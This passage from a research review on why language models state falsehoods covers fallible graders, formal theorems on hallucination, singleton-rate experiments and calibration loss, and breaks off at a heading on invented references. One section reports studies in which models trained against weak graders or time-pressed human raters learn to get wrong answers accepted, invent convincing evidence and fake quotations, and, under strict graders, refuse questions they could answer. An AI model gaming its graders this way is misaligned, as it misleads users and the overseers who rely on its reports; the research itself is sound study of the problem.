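If those rates had stayed fixed, the formula would predict better accuracy in all twelve pairs. Instead, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judges accepted more and more answers in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded this. After 100 to 150 training steps, they passed between 47% and 99% of wrong solutions. With one of the weaker judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. (The reward was a continuous score rather than a pass or fail, so this isn't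 an exact test of the formula, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that a grader's error rates may drift.)

One accepted solution was about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step was correct until the end, where the model added the numbers and got 31 instead of 41.

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller model still showed no detectable gain, so the judges can't explain its failure to improve. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end.

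In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, one model with 4 billion parameters both wrote and judged the answers. Training the model to prefer answers it had accepted raised its pass rate from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training on the correct answers produced no such inflation. When judges from three model families had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

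Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by having the model answer without reasoning. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × q − accuracy × (1 − v)

so it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions on which the model started at 89%, there was no inflation at all. The large effects therefore come from mathematics problems that the model usually got wrong, and they may not carry over to factual questions that it usually gets right.

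Models can exploit human graders in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had a model choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, the model wrote a program, and programmers had ten minutes to check it. The training reward for questions came from one of two reward models. For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

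| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. A model trained on true correctness did improve, and it misled raters far less often when it was wrong. The original and trained models both invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one example, it made up quotations with economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

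This experiment offered no option to abstain, but its figures show how far training can move the threshold in the illustration. With t = 0.75, raising q from 41% to 65% lowers the threshold from 58% to 28%. So if developers set the credit for abstaining at the start of training, it may be too small by the end.

Questioning the model can help people catch its errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants had to evaluate a model's claims without outside sources, and many of those who succeeded did so by asking targeted questions that exposed contradictions. According to the study, this would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent. Wen and colleagues found that their trained model contradicted itself less than the original did when defending wrong answers.

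*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded a model almost entirely for how much it changed the belief of a listener, which was another language model. Training greatly increased the model's use of false information and misrepresentation, especially when the listener was hard to persuade. A grader that can't check facts comes close to providing this reward, though few developers would choose it on purpose.

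### Graders with an answer key

A grader makes far fewer mistakes when it is given the correct answer. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) gave a model judge the official answers to mathematics questions and compared its marks with those from exact matching on about 70,000 responses. The two agreed 99.3% of the time. The judge only had to recognise, for example, that "35" and "the answer is 35" mean the same thing.

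Longer answers are harder to mark. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters used the official answers to legal questions to check a model judge's marks. The judge accepted 3% of the answers the raters considered wrong but rejected 15% of those they considered right, often because an answer was accurate but incomplete. If such a judge marked training answers with t = 0.75, the confidence threshold for answering would rise to 88%, making the model too cautious. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's marks on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

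A judge without an answer key can sometimes work out the answer itself. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so q can't exceed the judge's error rate.

This works for arithmetic but not for a birthday the judge has never seen. The judge would pick an arbitrary date and reject almost every answer, including the true one. If abstaining earned credit, the model would learn to abstain even when it could give the correct date.

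### What carries over to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026) observed this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. They then tested the models on questions not used in training.

At its default setting, their main judge accepted 70–80% of the models' answers before training, including many wrong ones. Models trained with this judge learned to answer every question, as the illustration predicts for a lenient grader. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with marks from an answer key.

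The effect of rewarding particular falsehoods mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept its own student's wrong answers, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The models had memorised individual wrong answers. The damage is therefore more limited than the commentator's account implies, because a grader's mistake about one fact rarely causes mistakes about others. The habit of guessing does carry over, and a lenient grader never discourages it.

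Yue and Vance then made the judge so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. In the terms of the illustration, v was about 8% and t was 50%, so abstaining had the higher expected reward even when the model was certain. After training, they tested Llama on questions about other former states, such as Yugoslavia, that had not appeared in training. It refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known. When they blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

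A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, because the judges doubted the same answers. Answer keys can also be too strict. On one dataset, the key rejected 37–39% of right answers because their wording differed from the reference. If the key never accepted a wrong answer, the threshold in the illustration would be about 81% instead of the intended 50%. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions in that dataset.

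A grader's knowledge of the right answers spread to new questions barely more than its mistakes did, correcting only about one answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance therefore tried a grader with no outside knowledge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 agreed, and abstention otherwise. On average, the results were within 0.2 points out of 100 of those obtained with the answer key. The method failed to match the key for a model that was confidently wrong on one dataset, so a developer still needs some correct answers to set the cutoff. All of these results concern short answers from small models, which leaves open whether mistakes spread further in long responses.

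### How much the Is-It-Valid theorem covers

The Is-It-Valid theorem uses the language model itself as the classifier, so its inequality does not include a grader's error rates. The theorem still holds for a model trained with a bad grader, but it may give no useful lower bound on the model's errors. For example, a model trained to give the same false answer to a question every time is always wrong, but its calibration gap cancels its misclassification rate in the inequality, as it did for the model that gave each unknown person the same wrong date.

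The result that abstaining never maximises an expected right-or-wrong score applies better to fallible graders. Its proof assumes that the grader gives abstentions no credit and accepts at least one other response, but the accepted response need not be true. The best-scoring strategy is then to give the response the grader is most likely to accept. However, Kalai and colleagues describe the test-taker's beliefs as being about the correct answer, and don't explore what happens when a grader accepts false answers or rejects true ones.

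The Methods section of the Nature article notes that model judges sometimes mark long, incorrect responses as correct, even in mathematics, and that this can encourage hallucination, but the article doesn't model the effect. This omission matters little for most of the ten benchmarks the article surveys, which use answer keys or automatic checks. Those benchmarks reward guessing mainly because they give abstentions no credit. The omission matters more for training on human preferences, where raters usually have no answer key and may score a convincing falsehood above both the truth and "I don't know".

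## Whether false statements can be avoided altogether

Better data, larger memories and more careful graders would each remove some false statements, but researchers disagree about whether anything could remove them all. *Hallucination is Inevitable* concludes that no training method can. Kalai and colleagues reply in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The theorems behind these claims don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what a language model has to do, such as answer every question or be able to produce every valid statement.

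### A game with valid examples only

One line of work starts from a game that Mark Gold described in 1967. A *language* in this game is any set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements. An adversary and a learning program share a possibly infinite list of languages L₁, L₂, L₃, and so on. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. The program can check whether a string belongs to any particular language on the list, but it gets no examples of strings outside K and no feedback on its guesses.

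In Gold's version, the program names a language after each new string. It *identifies* K if its guesses are right from some step onwards. Gold proved that for some quite simple lists of languages, no program can identify every language on the list. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains the proof with sequences of integers, and part of its example shows the idea.

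Suppose that K is either the set of all integers or the set of all integers from some limit upwards, where the limit is 0 or a negative integer. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the program guesses "0 and above". The program must eventually guess this, because otherwise it would fail when K is that set. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the program guesses "−1 and above", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so K is the set of all integers. But the program has guessed something else infinitely often, so it has not identified K.

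Kleinberg and Mullainathan require the program to output a string from K that the adversary has not revealed yet, rather than to name K. The program *generates in the limit* if all its outputs are valid from some step onwards. This is easy in the example. Any number above the highest one revealed so far is valid, whatever the lower limit is, so the program never has to find out what K is.

They prove that one program can do this for every *countable* list, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Trying the languages in order would not work, because if the set of all integers came first, no example would ever rule it out, and the program might keep producing numbers below the true limit.

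Their program looks for what they call *critical* languages. A language is critical if it contains every string revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains those strings. At step t, the program examines the first t languages, picks the last critical one among them, and outputs an unseen string from it.

To see why this works, consider the languages that come before K on the list, of which there are finitely many. Each one that doesn't contain all of K lacks some string of K, and the program can rule it out once the adversary reveals that string. Every remaining language before K then contains K, so K is critical from that point on. By definition, any critical language further down the list lies inside K. The program therefore picks either K or a subset of K, and all its outputs are valid. (A program can't always check whether one infinite language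 lies inside another, so the full proof compares larger and larger finite parts of them.)

The theorem doesn't limit how many examples the program may need before its errors stop, and the program can't tell when they have stopped. When the list is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a fixed number of examples is enough for the program to generate only valid strings from then on. For instance, if K is either all strings or all strings of even length, a new string of even length is always valid. No fixed number of examples would be enough to identify K, because the adversary could reveal a string of odd length at any later step.

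### Validity against breadth

The program keeps its outputs valid by being cautious. Suppose the list starts with the set of all integers, followed by "0 and above", "−1 and above" and so on, and the adversary has revealed the integers from −3 to 5. The program picks "−3 and above". It won't output −4, even if K contains every integer. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), on other lists the program starts with invalid strings and ends up generating from an ever smaller part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every successful program must give up breadth in this way.

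*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for many lists of languages, a model trained on random strings from K cannot reliably meet two requirements. The model must be able to produce only valid strings that were not in its training data, and it must have breadth, meaning that it can produce all of them. If no program can identify the languages in a list, then no model that writes one token at a time can meet both requirements with a probability that approaches 1 as the training set grows. Without the breadth requirement, success is possible for every countable list, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

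A small change to Gold's argument about the integers shows that validity and breadth conflict. Suppose a program achieves both. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the numbers the program could output, together with those already revealed, are exactly the integers from 0 upwards. This must happen eventually, because K might be that set. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues until the same is true of the integers from −1 upwards, and so on. K is then the set of all integers, but infinitely often the program can't output any number below the lowest one revealed, so it lacks breadth. It could avoid this only by including lower numbers before they are revealed, and those would be invalid if K had a lower limit.

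The general proof relies on being able to check whether a token-by-token model can produce a given string. If the model could produce exactly the strings in K, this check would show whether any given string is valid, and that would be enough to identify K. But the theorem concerns lists for which identification is impossible. The proof also covers models that call other software, such as a code interpreter. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, later work removed the need for such a check and proved the conflict for all kinds of generating programs. Their own paper shows that, under a mild condition, the conflict remains even if the model may leave out a finite number of valid strings.

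Under the theorem, a model fails if it gives even one invalid string a probability above zero. Neural networks normally give every token some positive probability, so unless the software cuts off improbable tokens, a network fails even if it makes only one false statement in a trillion. The theorem therefore sets no minimum hallucination rate. It also contains no critical threshold below which a model must become much less diverse, although *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes it as proof of one. Kalavasis and colleagues list how much breadth a model must lose at a given hallucination rate as an open problem.

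### What negative examples change

The conflict disappears if the program also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. Gold proved that a program can then identify every language on any countable list. At each step, the program picks the first language on the list that is consistent with all the labels so far. Each wrong language that comes before K contradicts some label, so the program eventually discards it and reaches K.

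In the example with integers, suppose the lower limit is −3. Once the program learns that −4 is invalid, it can discard the set of all integers and every set whose limit is below −3. Once it has also seen −3, only the right language is left, and it can output any integer from −3 upwards.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that negative examples make both validity and breadth possible for every countable list. They take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training, where people mark some of a model's outputs as bad. But Gold's proof assumes that every possible string eventually appears with a correct label. Human feedback covers only a tiny share of possible statements, and graders sometimes mark falsehoods as correct. One wrong label would be enough to make Gold's program discard K permanently. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the feedback that developers collect is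 enough to achieve both validity and breadth.

### Languages that force a certain rate of error

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, measure how often a program makes errors in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game. A program generates at rate β if, in the long run, at most a share β of its outputs are invalid. For any countable list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program makes only finitely many errors, so its long-run rate is zero. The lowest achievable rate can therefore be above zero only for uncountable collections of languages.

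The most extreme example is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary always reveals a number one higher than any that has appeared so far, including the program's own outputs. K contains only the numbers the adversary reveals, so the program never produces a new valid number. This is a worst-case counterpart to Kalai and Vempala's arbitrary facts, because the program can infer nothing about the rest of K from the numbers it has seen.

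Other collections force the program to err infinitely often, but at a rate that falls to zero. One example uses a tree in which every node branches in two. The top node holds one string, each node on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. K consists of all the strings along one endless path down the tree. When the adversary reveals a string from some node, the other strings at that node must be valid too, so the program can safely output one of them. It has to guess only when the adversary reveals a node's last string, and the adversary can then continue down a branch that the program did not pick.

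Using up 100 nodes takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 strings, so the program makes at most 100 errors in its first 5,050 steps, or about 2%. In its first 500,500 steps it makes at most 1,000, or 0.2%. The program never stops making errors, but it makes them less and less often.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every rate above zero, some collection allows that rate but no lower one. To force a rate of 30%, for example, let each node on the path contribute ten strings to K. Eight are fixed, and the other two can be any two from a pool of twenty. The adversary reveals the eight fixed strings first. During the first seven steps, the program can output a fixed string that is still unrevealed, but in the last three it has to guess. The adversary then avoids its guesses, both within the pool and among the node's eleven branches, so the program is wrong in three steps out of every ten.

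They also measure breadth, the share of K that the program outputs over the whole game. Kleinberg and Wei proved that on countable lists, a program can cover half of K while making only finitely many errors. No program can guarantee more than half, because the adversary might reveal the rest first. For larger collections, Panigrahi and colleagues show that for any share up to one half and any error rate above zero, there is a collection on which that share and that error rate are the best a program can achieve. On such a collection, accepting more errors doesn't increase breadth, and giving up breadth doesn't reduce errors.

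These collections are artificial, and the paper doesn't estimate a rate for real text. The game also assumes infinitely many valid strings. There are only finitely many birthdays, so a program that played long enough would see them all. Unlike the theorems about the game, the theorems about rare facts can give a minimum error rate for birthdays because they describe a model trained on a given amount of data.

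### A truth chosen to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* defines hallucination differently. It represents the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input. One wrong output among infinitely many is enough, and it doesn't have to be plausible. Both the model and f must be *computable*, meaning that some program can calculate them.

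The proof is a *diagonal argument*, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with any set of models that a program can list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and a list of all possible questions. The table shows the start of both lists, with made-up numerical answers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
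|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Truth that contradicts each model at least once | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Truth that contradicts each model infinitely often | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The fourth row adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, which runs 4, 2, 3, so Model 0 is wrong about Question 0, Model 1 about Question 1, and so on. In the last row, the correct answer to Question n is one higher than the highest answer given by Models 0 to n. Each model is then wrong about the question that shares its number and every later one. A program can calculate either set of correct answers by running the models. Since the list may consist of the training stages of a single model, every computable model has some computable truth that it gets wrong infinitely often.

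The proof first fixes the model and then chooses a truth, f, to contradict it. A different model that calculates f would make no errors. The theorem therefore shows that no single training procedure works for every possible truth. *Hallucination is Inevitable* concludes that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world either, because its formal world is part of the real one. That doesn't follow, because the proof doesn't show that a truth built to contradict a model resembles anything people ask about.

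Kalavasis and colleagues add that the definition requires a model to identify the truth exactly, which makes it much easier to prove that false statements are unavoidable. For example, a program that has seen the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s can't determine the next digit if either could follow.

According to the paper, its theorem for all computable models doesn't apply to a model that receives information about f from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

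### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that a single set of correct answers can make every possible model wrong on infinitely many inputs. But they point out that infinitely many inputs can have a total probability close to zero.

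Suppose users ask Question 1 half of the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error in only about one response in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, with as much confidence as one likes. The algorithm needs enough training examples, all correct and drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. This works for any set of correct answers, even one that no program can compute. The algorithm memorises the answers to short inputs and returns an empty output for everything else. Very long inputs are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough training set covers nearly all the inputs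 users are likely to give.

If inputs consist of 26 letters and a space, and the algorithm has to memorise those of up to 20 characters, the formula in the proof requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues, who don't recommend the method, show that without any assumptions about language, no algorithm could manage with much less data in the worst case.

Their reply is a convincing answer to the diagonal argument. That argument is compatible with an error rate close to zero, so if a model often makes false statements in practice, the cause must lie in its data or algorithm. The reply is also consistent with the theorem about facts seen only once. With this much data, almost no facts that users ask about would be missing, so that theorem's minimum error rate would also be close to zero.

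Probabilistic versions of the diagonal argument have the same weakness. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the argument to models that choose their outputs at random. For each model, they pick one input and declare the model's most probable output to be wrong. If there are a million possible outputs, the probability of the most probable one could be as low as one in a million, so the proof guarantees no higher chance of error than that.

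Wang and colleagues also prove that a model can avoid these limits by querying an *oracle*, a source that supplies answers the model can't calculate, and they present this as a theory of why retrieval works. But their proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where a real database is wrong or incomplete.

### Allowing the model to abstain

*Hallucination is Inevitable* is not entirely consistent about abstention. Under its formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever the ground-truth function f gives some other answer. But the paper later says that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. According to the paper, a model can't answer questions outside its training data and be right under every possible ground truth.

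*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) restates the problem for models that may abstain. It uses known results to describe a trade-off between avoiding hallucinations by abstaining and answering a large set of questions with guaranteed correctness, and it claims no new theorem.

A standard argument shows why computability forces such a trade-off. Suppose a model answers every question about what a program outputs with 0, 1 or "I don't know". Someone writes a program that asks the model what the program itself outputs. The program then outputs 1 if the model answers 0, and outputs 0 otherwise.

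If the model answers 0 or 1, it is wrong. If it abstains, it makes no error but fails to answer a question whose correct answer is 0. Its developers could add this answer by hand, but someone could then write a new program to defeat the improved model. Computability therefore prevents any model from answering all such questions correctly, but a model can still avoid false statements by abstaining on the difficult ones.

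*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem concerns systems that always answer and that consistently handle rewordings of the same question, such as "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" On certain classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic, any such system hallucinates infinitely often. A system that reasons consistently and is never wrong must in effect calculate when to say "I don't know". The theorem doesn't show that practical methods, such as abstaining whenever a model's confidence is low, perform this calculation.

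### A lookup table with a calculator

Kalai and colleagues show that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It has a database that answers a limited list of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator that handles arithmetic such as 3 + 8. It responds to everything else with "I don't know". As long as the database is correct, the system never makes a false statement.

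This refutes the unqualified claim that every language model must hallucinate. It doesn't refute the theorems, because the system fails to meet their conditions.

The system is badly calibrated. If the training text answers every question and the system can answer only 10% of them, its calibration gap is 0.9. A gap that large cancels the minimum error rate in the classification theorem. The same happens with a model that always writes "I don't know".

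The system also lacks breadth, because it can't produce any fact that is missing from its database, however many examples of valid text its developers collect. It abstains on most of the inputs for which the function in *Hallucination is Inevitable* has an answer, and these abstentions are hallucinations under that paper's formal definition.

The calculator can make new true statements, because it can add numbers that nobody has added before. This is compatible with Das and Srivastava's theorem, which links hallucination to new statements only when all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In arithmetic, unseen statements are not equally likely to be true, because rules determine which ones are correct.

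A lookup table also has the advantage that it identifies exactly which questions it can answer. A language model has to estimate this, and even a calibrated model may not distinguish the answers it should withhold, just as a forecaster who announces the yearly average every day doesn't distinguish one day from another. A model with too little memory may have a similar problem because it may give some falsehoods the same score as facts.

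*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a well-calibrated model that hallucinates 25% of the time when it answers every question. To reduce that rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The simulation used one distribution of confidence, chosen to match published measurements, so the figure would differ for other models. A model that was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones would withhold fewer correct answers.

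### What each theorem requires

The table lists what a model would have to give up to avoid each theorem's conclusion. Extra information can also be enough in two cases. Negative examples remove the conflict that Kalavasis and colleagues describe, and *Hallucination is Inevitable* does not cover models that have a reliable outside source of facts.

| Theorem | Main assumptions | What a model must give up |
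|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues on arbitrary facts | The model is calibrated, and the data don't show which unseen statements are true | Calibration |
| Das and Srivastava | All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and few are | New statements |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model sees only valid examples, which aren't enough to identify the language | Breadth |
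| Panigrahi and colleagues | The possible languages are too many to number, and the program must produce a string at every step | Answering at every step |
| *Hallucination is Inevitable* | Every input has one correct output, and any computable function could be the truth | Answering some of the questions |
| Bastounis and colleagues | The system always answers, and treats rewordings of a question consistently | Answering some of the questions |
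| *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* | The model may abstain, but no program can answer all the questions correctly | Answering some questions that have a correct answer |

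## Whether rare facts explain the errors that models make

The theorem about facts seen only once predicts that a calibrated model will state falsehoods at least about as often as facts appear only once in its training data. In small experiments, false statements did increase with the rate of such facts, but that rate alone predicted their number poorly. Invented references to books and papers are harder to explain this way, because real references usually appear many times in training data.

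### Changing the singleton rate

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experimental test of the bound. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for PNAS, which published it in February 2026.

They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each fact a random number of times, following a Pareto distribution, so that most facts had few copies and a few had very many. They then drew 10,000 training examples from this pool. Changing the shape of the distribution varied the singleton rate from about 0 to 100%.

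The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0 to about 50%. Using the singleton rate as a forecast would therefore have predicted twice as many errors as the models made. This is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term is 0.07. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a model with a singleton rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of 50% must therefore have a miscalibration of at least 0.43.

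Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned T5-small, T5-large, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, four transformers that are small by current standards. Each training text was an invented biography that gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on fewer singletons learned faster, wrote fewer false biographies and completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" more accurately.

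These results fit the theorem, but they also fit other explanations. When the number of examples is fixed, a lower singleton rate means fewer different biographies. Of 10,000 examples with a singleton rate of 15.5%, 1,550 are singletons and the rest cover at most 4,225 biographies, so the training data contains at most 5,775 different biographies. At 99.8%, it contains at least 9,980. A model with limited memory would also make fewer errors on the smaller set. Bigram models choose the year from the genre alone, so they can easily combine parts of two true biographies into a false one, and training on more different biographies gives them more ways to do this.

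### Repeating some of the examples

The bound also implies that a less calibrated model could hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating part of the training data. In one set of bigram experiments, repeating 312 facts out of 5,000 raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Repeating all 5,000 facts had no effect because it left every probability unchanged.

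T5-small was trained on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. Late in training, 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40% and miscalibration rose. Accuracy on prompts stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have continued to improve slowly.

If we recounted the singletons after this repetition, the rate would be only about 18%, since the copies enlarge the training set and some of them are copies of singletons. But the copies aren't new draws from the source and reveal no missing facts, so 27.65% remains the right estimate of the missing mass. Miao and Kearns instead attribute the improvement to the model becoming overconfident about a few facts, all of them true, and so less often producing uncertain statements, which include most of the falsehoods. They take this as a reason not to remove every duplicate from training data, though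 they warn that a model may then bring up the repeated facts too often.

The effect of repetition depended on its timing, which the theorem doesn't explain. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models, and early repetition left it unchanged. In both GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10% and late repetition increased it. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. Miao and Kearns suspect that the difference comes from how T5 and GPT-2 process text, but they did not test this.

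They also considered treating the bound as an equation, with one coefficient for the singleton rate and another for miscalibration. The coefficients varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they studied only the direction of each effect. The experiments therefore give no formula for calculating a commercial model's error rate from its singleton rate and miscalibration.

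### Singletons and scientific discoveries

Uzunoglu and colleagues looked at the true statements that a model can make beyond its data. They prove an upper limit on discoveries that has the same ingredients as the bound on hallucinations. Let β be the highest probability of truth among the plausible but unsettled candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ over a training set of N examples,

expected discovery rate ≤ β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N))

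provided that the groups used to measure calibration never mix these candidates with statements from the training data. They also prove a lower limit that rises with the singleton rate.

To test this, they built fine-tuning sets from real scientific data, with singleton rates from 0 to 100%. They did not count singletons in the pretraining text. One task was to propose the formula of a material with given properties, using records from the Materials Project database. In this task, a singleton was an example whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once, so water and hydrogen peroxide would count as the same combination. The other task was to find a small edit to a stretch of DNA that would change its activity in a specified way.

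The two models tested, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, made more discoveries in both tasks as the singleton rate rose, but the effect was modest. In 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula for 21.3% of newly listed materials after training without singletons and 27.8% after training on singletons alone. Most of its ability to find new materials evidently came from something other than the singletons in the fine-tuning set.

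Hallucinations followed a less simple pattern. On unseen materials from the same snapshot of the database as the training set, they rose along with discoveries, as the missing-mass argument predicts. On materials listed later, they fell. At every singleton rate, 98–99% of the model's output in this test lay outside its training data, so a larger share of discoveries left a smaller share of errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the singleton rate estimates what is missing from the source of the training data, and the later materials had a noticeably different mix of elements. The same caution applies to user questions that differ from a model's training text. (An output also counted as a hallucination if it differed from the recorded formula, even if it described a real material with the requested properties.)

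Training for three or five passes over the same data instead of one made calibration error grow with the singleton rate, and the link between singletons and discoveries disappeared. This supports the role of calibration in both theorems.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Newer studies of other models find the same loss of calibration after post-training that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 in 2023. These studies need access to the model from both before and after post-training, so they cover open models rather than the leading closed ones.

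*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured *expected calibration error*, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged across ten groups of predictions sorted by confidence.

| Model | Calibration error before post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
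|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy improved in all six cases. Calibration error rose by 0.158 on average, of which 0.131 came from the training and the rest from the chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user supplied it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that Gemma 3 27B's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, while its accuracy fell slightly.

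How well a model is calibrated after post-training depends on the training method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B on free-text answers. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on examples minimises cross-entropy, as pretraining does, so it also encourages calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used this method to restore calibration in Qwen3 models whose training had ended with reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on their own correct answers reduced the average calibration error to 0.034.

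The theorem's premise that the model is calibrated is plausible for base models and usually false for assistants. Kalai and colleagues say that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, but a poorly calibrated model can still hallucinate. Suppose a base model gives two possible answers to a question probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each is right that often. If it draws its answer at random, it errs 48% of the time. If post-training then changes the probabilities to 95% and 5% without adding any knowledge, the calibration error is 0.35, but the model still errs 41% of the time. The repetition in Miao and Kearns' experiments made models overconfident about true statements, whereas ordinary post-training can make them overconfident about whatever they answer. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate subtracts both kinds of miscalibration, so it can fall far below the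 real error rate.

### Common facts and newly taught facts

Models answer questions about common facts more accurately than questions about rare ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues review several studies, including one from 2023 by Kandpal and colleagues, in which recall fell substantially for facts that were rare in the pretraining data. The gap was still considerable in larger models. This fits both main explanations. If few documents mention a subject, the fact that a user asks about is more likely to be missing from the training data, and a model with little memory is also more likely to fail to retain it.

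Fine-tuning on new facts can also cause errors. According to the same review, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learn examples containing new facts more slowly than examples that agree with what they already know. Once a model has learned the new examples, its tendency to hallucinate increases in proportion to their number.

The missing-mass argument could account for this if most of the new facts appear only once in the fine-tuning data, because a calibrated model would then learn to make statements that aren't in that data. Limited memory could account for it if the new facts displace old ones. Fine-tuning may also train the model to answer questions even when it hasn't learned the answers, because each new fact is an example of doing so. Repeating each new fact several times in the data would help distinguish these explanations, because repetition lowers the singleton rate,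 leaves the number of facts to store unchanged, and gives the model more examples of answering questions whose answers it hadn't learned.

### Invented references

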